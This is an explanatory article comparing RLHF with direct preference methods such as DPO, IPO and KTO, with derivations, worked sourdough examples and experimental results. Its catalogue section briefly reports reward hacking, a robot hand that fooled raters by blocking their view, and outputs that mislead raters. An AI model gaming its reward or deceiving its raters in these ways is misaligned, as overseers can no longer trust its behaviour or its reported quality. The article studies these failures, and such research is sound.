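# Whether direct preference optimization and other successors to RLHF escape its limitations

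## How RLHF works and where it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers ask people to compare answers, fit a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat were all trained with some version of this method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no second model and, in its basic form, without generating new answers during training. Whether DPO and its many variants escape each known problem with RLHF depends on which part of RLHF causes it.

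RLHF grew out of the difficulty of writing down a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such functions can easily reward the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons instead, and the name RLHF came about a decade later. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats that recipe as canonical but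 notes that RLHF has since become one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

### The three stages

Suppose a user writes: "My sourdough loaf came out dense. What went wrong?" A raw language model, which has only learned to continue internet text, may carry on with more questions from a baking forum. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model further on example prompts with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such responses and used some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions, and because it generates text by random sampling, it gives a different answer each time. Here are two:

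- Answer A: the dough probably rose for too short a time, and a finger pressed into it will show whether it is ready.
- Answer B: a compliment on the baker's ambition, then nine possible causes in no particular order.

The second stage, reward modelling, begins when a labeler picks one of them, say A. The result is a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each of 33,000 prompts. Developers then take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer, so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. This is the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links its scores to people's choices:

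P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

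loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so a confident wrong prediction costs more. There is a limit to how well this can go. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of them predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labelers outside the training group with 69.6%.

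In the third stage the language model, now called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward when prompts x come from a dataset and responses y come from the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. If A and B were the only possible answers and the SFT model gave each of them half the time, the best policy at β = 0.5 would give A about 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. (DPO's derivation starts from the general form of this solution.)

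Ouyang and colleagues pursued this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and the actual score minus this estimate is the response's "advantage". The update makes the tokens (word fragments) of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a better-than-expected response by more than 20% brings no further gain in that round.

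Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the 31,000 prompts used in the third stage of training had no human labels. The policy produced responses that no labeler had seen, so the reward model scored each one by extrapolation.

### A catalogue from 2023

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts 23 known problems with RLHF by the stage at which they arise. It labels 13 "tractable", meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and 10 "fundamental", meaning that overcoming them would require a method other than RLHF.

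Ten entries concern the feedback. Raters may lack information. A robot hand trained on flat images of a three-dimensional scene learned to move into the raters' line of sight to an object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. Even raters who have the information may miss what matters. In one study the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A comparison also leaves out how much better one response is. Suppose raters always value plain responses at 1, but value subtle ones at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice the merit and at 0 otherwise. The subtle responses are worth 4 on average, yet they lose 60% of the comparisons.

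Five entries concern the reward model. A single score cannot express disagreement among labelers. If six in ten like the brisk answer about sourdough and four like the encouraging one, training treats the minority's view as noise. Even with perfect labels, many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and one of them may reward brevity or a confident tone instead of good advice. Reinforcement learning then exploits such flaws. Without a KL penalty, it has often led language models to produce nonsense that scores well.

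The six problems listed for the policy would remain even if the reward model matched the raters exactly. A policy that performs well on ordinary prompts can fail on prompts that an attacker designs. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, and OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. The policy also inherits patterns from the pretrained model. If a confident tone and correct answers go together in the pretrained model's output, training can reinforce the tone. The last two problems concern how the policy and the reward model interact. Reward models are least accurate on unfamiliar responses, which the policy tends to produce.

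Calling a limitation of RLHF "fundamental", as Casper and colleagues do, does not imply that another method would avoid it. They attribute the difficulty of judging hard tasks to the limits of human intelligence, and they call the problem of using one reward for a diverse society a limitation of AI alignment in general. Some entries in their survey are supported by controlled experiments, but the one on power-seeking rests mostly on theory about optimal agents. At least one entry is dated. The survey describes reinforcement learning as unstable and hard to reproduce, whereas Lambert now describes its use on language models as robust and scalable, though still far more demanding to set up than DPO.

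### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, one of these problems, begins when further optimization of a proxy for quality lowers true quality. Researchers have measured the curve that relates true quality to the amount of optimization. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people value.

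Finding that point takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

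In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

where R is the gain in gold score, a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = a/(2b), so a smaller b allows more optimization before quality declines. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. The best-of-n formula also passed a proper test: the researchers chose it on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

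In this setup the KL penalty, RLHF's standard safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Fresh labels looked more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same from round to round.

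A riddle in the paper's appendix illustrates both the effect and a limit of the experiment. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado, had a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the trend is clean only on average. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. The curve measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want.

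### The catalogue against the two removals

DPO and its relatives remove the separate reward model from the pipeline and, in their basic form, the sampling of new responses during training. The table shows whether these removals affect each of the 23 entries. The first three columns follow Casper and colleagues. The last column is an inference from how the pipeline fits together, and "touch" means a change for better or worse.

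| Stage | Problem | 2023 label | Could removing the reward model or the sampling touch it in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Unrepresentative raters | Tractable | No: the labels are the same |
| Feedback | Raters with harmful biases | Tractable | No |
| Feedback | Raters who poison the data | Tractable | No |
| Feedback | Careless mistakes | Tractable | No |
| Feedback | Raters who see only part of the situation | Tractable | No |
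| Feedback | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | No |
| Feedback | Outputs that mislead raters | Fundamental | Sampling: perhaps, since training no longer searches for new ones |
| Feedback | Biased choice of examples | Tractable | Sampling: yes, since a fixed dataset then matters more |
| Feedback | Cost against quality of labels | Fundamental | Reward model: perhaps, since it extends labels to unlabelled responses |
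| Feedback | Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental | No: a comparison carries the same information |
| Reward model | One person's values do not fit a reward function | Fundamental | Only if the new method stops assuming a reward |
| Reward model | One reward for a diverse society | Fundamental | Only if the new method stops assuming a single reward |
| Reward model | Wrong generalization from correct labels | Fundamental | Reward model: yes, unless the error moves into the policy |
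| Reward model | Reward hacking | Fundamental | Both: yes |
| Reward model | Reward models are hard to evaluate | Tractable | Reward model: yes, since there is no separate model to test |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to run well | Tractable | Sampling: yes |
| Policy | Vulnerability to attackers | Tractable | No direct route |
| Policy | Failure in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental | Sampling: perhaps, since it changes which responses training covers |
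| Policy | Power-seeking by optimal agents | Fundamental | Sampling: perhaps, since the argument concerns reinforcement learning |
| Policy | Biases of the pretrained model | Tractable | No: it remains the starting point |
| Policy | Loss of variety in answers | Tractable | Sampling: perhaps |
| Joint training | Shifts between the reward model's data and the policy's output | Tractable | Both: yes |
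| Joint training | When to collect fresh labels | Tractable | Both: yes |

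## How DPO, IPO and KTO train on preferences directly

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the best balance between reward and closeness to the reference policy. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had already derived an exact formula for that policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula to give the reward for which a given policy would be best. They then fitted that reward to people's comparisons, which trains the policy because the policy defines the reward.

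### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the objective that PPO pursues:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so a single average can hold them. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

minimize E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the fraction. The quantity in brackets is then the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This denominator is positive for every response, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing each value by their sum, Z(x), makes them a probability distribution:

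π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective, written in terms of π*, is to minimize the average of KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x) over prompts. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, so changing π doesn't affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at π = π*. The best policy's probability for each response is therefore the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

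Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁹³ responses of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

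P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

The formula now expresses people's choices through two policies alone. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, just as in reward modelling:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

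DPO uses the reward model's loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward. Computing the loss for a preference pair requires the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy.

An example with three possible answers shows how the reward determines the optimal policy and can then be recovered from it. Suppose the SFT model answers the sourdough question with A, the advice about rising time, 30% of the time; B, the compliment and nine causes, 50% of the time; and C, a remark that sourdough is difficult, 20% of the time. Let A have a reward of 1 and the others 0, with β = 1. Then Z = 0.3e + 0.5 + 0.2 ≈ 1.52, and the optimal policy is as follows.

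| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.42 |

Someone who saw only the two columns of probabilities could recover the reward difference between A and B: 0.58 − (−0.42) = 1. The original level of the rewards is lost, since each log ratio equals the reward minus log Z, or 0.42. But the level affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. (Whether DPO training actually arrives at the RLHF optimum depends on further conditions.)

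### What a DPO update does

Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by β times a weight, the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 above the rejected one's, the weight is about 5%. If it is 3 below, the weight is about 95%. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

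The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose many people compare A and B, and 73% choose A. When A's implicit reward is 1 above B's, each label for A acts to increase the difference with a weight of 0.27, and each label for B acts to reduce it with a weight of 0.73. Since 73% of the labels are for A and 27% are for B, the two effects cancel, and the labels for B keep the difference from growing further.

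The default β in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments was 0.1. At that setting, an implicit reward difference of 1 requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this increase because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers have 200 tokens, each token of A need only become about 2.5% more likely and each token of B about 2.5% less likely.

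The implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so a response with a higher implicit reward can still be less probable. In the example with three answers, β = 2 would leave B slightly more likely than A (41.9% against 41.4%), although A's implicit reward would still be higher by 1. Such mismatches are common in practice. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that models trained with DPO gave the chosen response a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

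Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier itself. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The evidence on dialogue was thinner because the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than its base model. They compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead, and DPO did about as well or better.

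PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward throughout training, whereas DPO never measures the KL divergence. DPO uses the reference policy only in its implicit reward. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the KL constraint in DPO applies only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads to it. It therefore matters where the optimal solution lies.

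### Preferences without dissent

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when every label prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model can match such data only with an infinite reward difference, because σ(z) approaches 1 but never reaches it. DPO's loss on the pair therefore keeps falling as the implicit reward difference grows, from 0.0067 at a difference of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, and in the limit the policy never gives answer B. This limit is the same whether β is 0.01 or 100, because β changes only how far the probabilities must move for a given fall in the loss.

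In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference is unanimous. Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one pair of responses with one label. A few more labels per pair would not remove the problem. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A, in which case DPO treats the preference for A as certain.

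RLHF's reward model minimizes the same loss on the same labels, so in theory RLHF has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues argue that it does less harm in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit the data and keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty then works as intended. If the reward model scores A 5 points above B and the reference policy gives both equally often, the optimal policy still gives B 0.7% of the time at β = 1 and 27% of the time at β = 5. On this account, removing the reward model also removes a safeguard. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and on how developers usually train reward models. Azar and colleagues ran no experiments with RLHF. They note that stopping DPO early can also limit the damage.

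### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximize. They wrote a general objective in which y comes from the policy and y′ from the distribution that supplied the dataset:

maximize E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′, given x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function grows without limit as q approaches 1, so an improvement from a 99% to a 99.3% chance of winning counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so each percentage point counts the same.

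*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a response's expected win rate as its reward. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL term can always limit its influence, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh that term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. IPO also does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Win rates are defined even when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of reward scores can reproduce.

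However, a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of people's preferences, the reference policy and the distribution the compared responses came from. If most responses in the dataset are so bad that both A and B beat them easily, A's win rate will hardly exceed B's, and IPO will do little to favor A over B.

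The route from this objective to a usable loss resembles the derivation of DPO. The optimal policy has the same exponential form, with the win rate w(y) in place of the reward. For any two responses it therefore satisfies

log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − log(π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β

Azar and colleagues call the left side h and fit it by least squares. The win rates are unknown, but they proved that individual labels can stand in for them: the target for h is 1/β if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. Each preference pair counts once in each order. With the chosen response first, the squared error is (h − 1/β)². With the rejected response first, h changes sign and the squared error is h². The sum of the two is smallest at h = 1/(2β), so up to a constant and a scale factor the loss is

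IPO loss = (log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β))²

Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's loss rises again if the difference between the log ratios exceeds 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. (The original paper writes τ for β.) Suppose response A always beats response B and the reference policy produces each half the time. IPO's optimal policy then produces A 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's optimal policy produces A every time at all three values.

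A simulation by Azar and colleagues shows how DPO can fit random outcomes as if they were preferences. They took 1,000 equally preferred responses and drew 1,000 random comparisons between them. By chance, some responses only won and others only lost, but the correct policy would give all 1,000 equal probability. At low β, both DPO and IPO fitted the noise, and DPO pushed the probability of some losing responses down to about e⁻⁵⁷. As β rose, IPO's policy approached the correct one while DPO's stayed far from it. In a smaller version with 100 responses, both methods reached the correct policy given enough comparisons, but IPO needed only a fraction as many.

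IPO's finite target is a fixed improvement over the reference policy, which may be too small to reverse that policy's ranking of two responses, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. In the sourdough example, the reference policy gives B 50% of the time and A 30%, so the log ratio of A to B is −0.51. At β = 1 the target adds 0.5, which leaves A slightly less likely than B even if every labeler prefers A. A lower β would correct the order, but it would also let the policy move further from the reference on every other pair.

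IPO also does not keep each response close to its reference probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. If training halves both probabilities, the loss on that pair stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

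Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small tables of probabilities rather than a language model. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs may partly make up for the lack of disagreement about any one pair. In tests on language models, IPO's theoretical advantage has not reliably produced better answers. Meng and colleagues compared nine offline methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 questions against a fixed set of its own. After correction for length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 15.1% of the comparisons when trained with DPO and 11.8% with IPO. When training started from a version of Mistral that had already learned to follow instructions, the figures were 26.8% and 20.3%. But these scores measure how much a judge likes the answers, while IPO is mainly meant to control how far the policy moves.

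### KTO and single responses

DPO and IPO both need someone to compare two responses to the same prompt. Much of the feedback that companies could collect is simpler, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes.

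According to prospect theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between monetary gambles. For a typical person, a gain of z dollars had a subjective value of z^0.88, and a loss of z dollars had a value of −2.25 · z^0.88. Gaining $100 is then worth 58 units, and losing $100 is worth −129. Gaining $200 is worth 106, less than twice as much as gaining $100.

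KTO applies this idea to the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Writing ρ for log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the losses are

- for a response marked good: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀)))
- for a response marked bad: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ)))

The logistic function replaces the power function, which proved numerically unstable in training. It keeps the general shape, flattening out for large gains and large losses. The coefficients λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable examples. If β = 0.1, ρ = 12, z₀ = 2 and both coefficients are 1, a response has a loss of 0.27 if the rater marked it good and 0.73 if bad.

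The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of ρ over the policy's own responses. KTO therefore compares each response with the average over the responses the policy might produce, whereas DPO compares the chosen response with one rejected response. If training raises the probability of a good response in a crude way that also moves the policy far from the reference policy, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain. To make progress, the policy has to learn what distinguishes good responses.

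Measuring z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy, which KTO is meant to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of training examples and pair each prompt with the response to the next one, so the sourdough question might be paired with an answer about tax returns. They average ρ over these mismatched pairs and replace a negative result with zero. This estimate is biased, but it takes only one extra pass through the model. Because they treat z₀ as a constant when computing each update, it can change the size of an example's update but not its direction. A response marked good is therefore always pushed toward higher probability, with no finite target like IPO's.

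KTO differs from DPO most on examples where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. When the policy strongly favors the rejected response, DPO gives the pair nearly full weight. KTO's update is largest when ρ is near z₀ and shrinks as ρ moves away in either direction, so KTO largely ignores a response marked good that the policy has come to consider very unlikely. This protects the policy from mistaken labels, but it also keeps KTO from learning from difficult examples that are labeled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for paired data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier pairs and for feedback that comes as single labels.

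KTO matched or beat DPO in its developers' experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. It still scored 50.0% when KTO trained on only one response from each pair, and 49.5% when they removed z₀ from the loss. With a different model, Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to compensate. Meng and colleagues found the opposite on AlpacaEval 2, where KTO scored 13.1% to DPO's 15.1% on the base Mistral model, and 24.5% to 26.8% on the instruction-tuned one. Which method does better seems to depend on the task and the tuning. KTO's best learning rate, for example, is usually 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

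These results do not show that KTO works because of the psychology behind it. By default λ_D and λ_U are both 1, which removes the loss aversion for which prospect theory is best known, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that putting somewhat more total weight on good examples than on bad ones usually worked better. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. In practice, KTO is attractive because it accepts cheaper data. It has also been used beyond chat. *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

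### SLiC-HF, SimPO and ORPO

Other offline methods change different parts of the loss. SLiC-HF (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) stops pushing a pair apart once the log probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and it replaces the KL penalty with a supervised fine-tuning term. SimPO (Meng and colleagues) drops the reference policy, defines the implicit reward as β times the average log probability per token, and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin. ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning by adding a term that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one.

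SimPO and ORPO save memory by dropping the frozen reference model, but they also lose its role in keeping the policy from drifting. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift, and report that the KL divergence stayed low in their experiments. Hong and colleagues included the odds term in ORPO because fine-tuning on chosen responses alone made the rejected ones more likely too.

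An offline method may also use a reward model before training begins. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and labelled the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The loss contained no reward model, but the labels came from one and reflected any errors it made. The table covers only the training step, in each method's basic form.

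| Method | Paired data | Bradley–Terry model | Reference policy | Explicit reward model | On-policy samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes, for the reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IPO | Yes | No: win rates | Yes | No | No |
| KTO | No: single responses marked good or bad | No: a value function based on prospect theory | Yes | No | No |
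| SLiC-HF | Yes | No: a fixed margin | No: a fine-tuning term instead | No, though one may rank the pairs beforehand | No |
| SimPO | Yes | Yes, with an added margin | No | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | Similar form, with odds in place of rewards | No | No | No |

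## When DPO and RLHF give the same result

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from RLHF's objective, so people often call the two methods equivalent. The derivation supports a narrower statement. Both methods have the same optimal policy if three conditions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r.
- The language model can represent the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z.
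- The data contain enough comparisons to determine the reward difference between any two responses to a prompt.

RLHF's reward model then recovers r, apart from a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict the choices people make, which requires the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt to differ by the same amount as their values of r. This difference determines the ratio of their probabilities. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, only one policy has these ratios, and it is the optimal policy that RLHF finds.

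The data doesn't have to include every pair of responses. If people compare A with B and B with C, the difference in reward between A and C follows. But a response that appears in no comparison could have any reward, and DPO's loss doesn't depend on the probability the policy gives it. The argument also assumes that training reaches the minimum of each loss, which real training only approximates.

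### Policies that cannot express the reward

The second condition would hold for a policy with a separate adjustable probability for every response. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* makes the general point that DPO's rearranged formula no longer holds once training constrains the policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in that case.

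Each setting of the parameters gives a policy, and each policy defines an implicit reward. A limited policy can therefore express only some rewards. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO picks the expressible reward that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p(y, y′) ‖ q(y, y′))

The sum runs over pairs of responses. For each pair, n is the number of times people compared the two responses, p is the true chance that they prefer y to y′, and q is the implicit reward's prediction of p. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, DPO has to fit some pairs badly, and which pairs those are depends on the counts.

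Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The policy has one parameter, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^t, e^(−t), 1). At the start, t is 0, each response has a probability of one third, and the mean reward is 2. Raising t makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and no value of t makes both more likely than response 3.

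Suppose β is 10 and nearly all the data compare response 1 with response 3. The policy's implicit reward is 10t higher for response 1 than for response 3, and the true difference is 1, so DPO moves t to 0.1. This fits the common comparison perfectly, but it lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 30% and the mean reward to 1.97.

RLHF with the true reward moves t the other way, because raising t mostly shifts probability from response 2 to response 1, which lowers the mean reward. RLHF lowers t to about −0.05, where the mean reward is 2.02. Beyond that point, the KL penalty outweighs further gains. With a correct reward, RLHF's optimum cannot have a lower mean reward than the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty.

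The same arithmetic gives DPO's result for other mixes of comparisons.

| Method and data | t | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.935 |
| DPO, mostly 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.941 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.009 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.008 |
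| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.009 |

When most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, DPO moves the policy too far from the reference. The mean reward is higher than RLHF's, but the increase in the KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

These differences are small because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, DPO's default, training DPO on data that mostly compare responses 1 and 3 moves t to 10, and the policy gives response 1 more than 99.99% of the time, for a mean reward of 2.00. RLHF moves t to about −20, and its policy gives response 2 almost every time, for a mean reward of 3.00. More data of the same kind or a better optimizer would not help DPO. Missing coverage doesn't explain its lower reward either, because the reference policy covers all three responses equally.

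RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model can give each response its own score, so any mix of comparisons that links the three responses will recover the rewards. The limited policy has to compromise only afterwards, and that compromise depends on how often the policy would produce each response, whereas in DPO it depends on how often people compared each pair.

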